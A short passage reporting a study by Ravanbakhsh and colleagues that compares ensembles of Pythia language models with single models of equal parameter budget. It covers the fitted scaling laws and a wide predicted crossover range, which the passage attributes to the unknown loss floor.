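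Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with the same budget, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Their fitted laws predict that a pair of Pythia models would eventually beat a single model with the same total number of parameters and the same training data. This would happen somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model, far beyond the sizes they measured. The range is so wide mostly because the loss floor is unknown.
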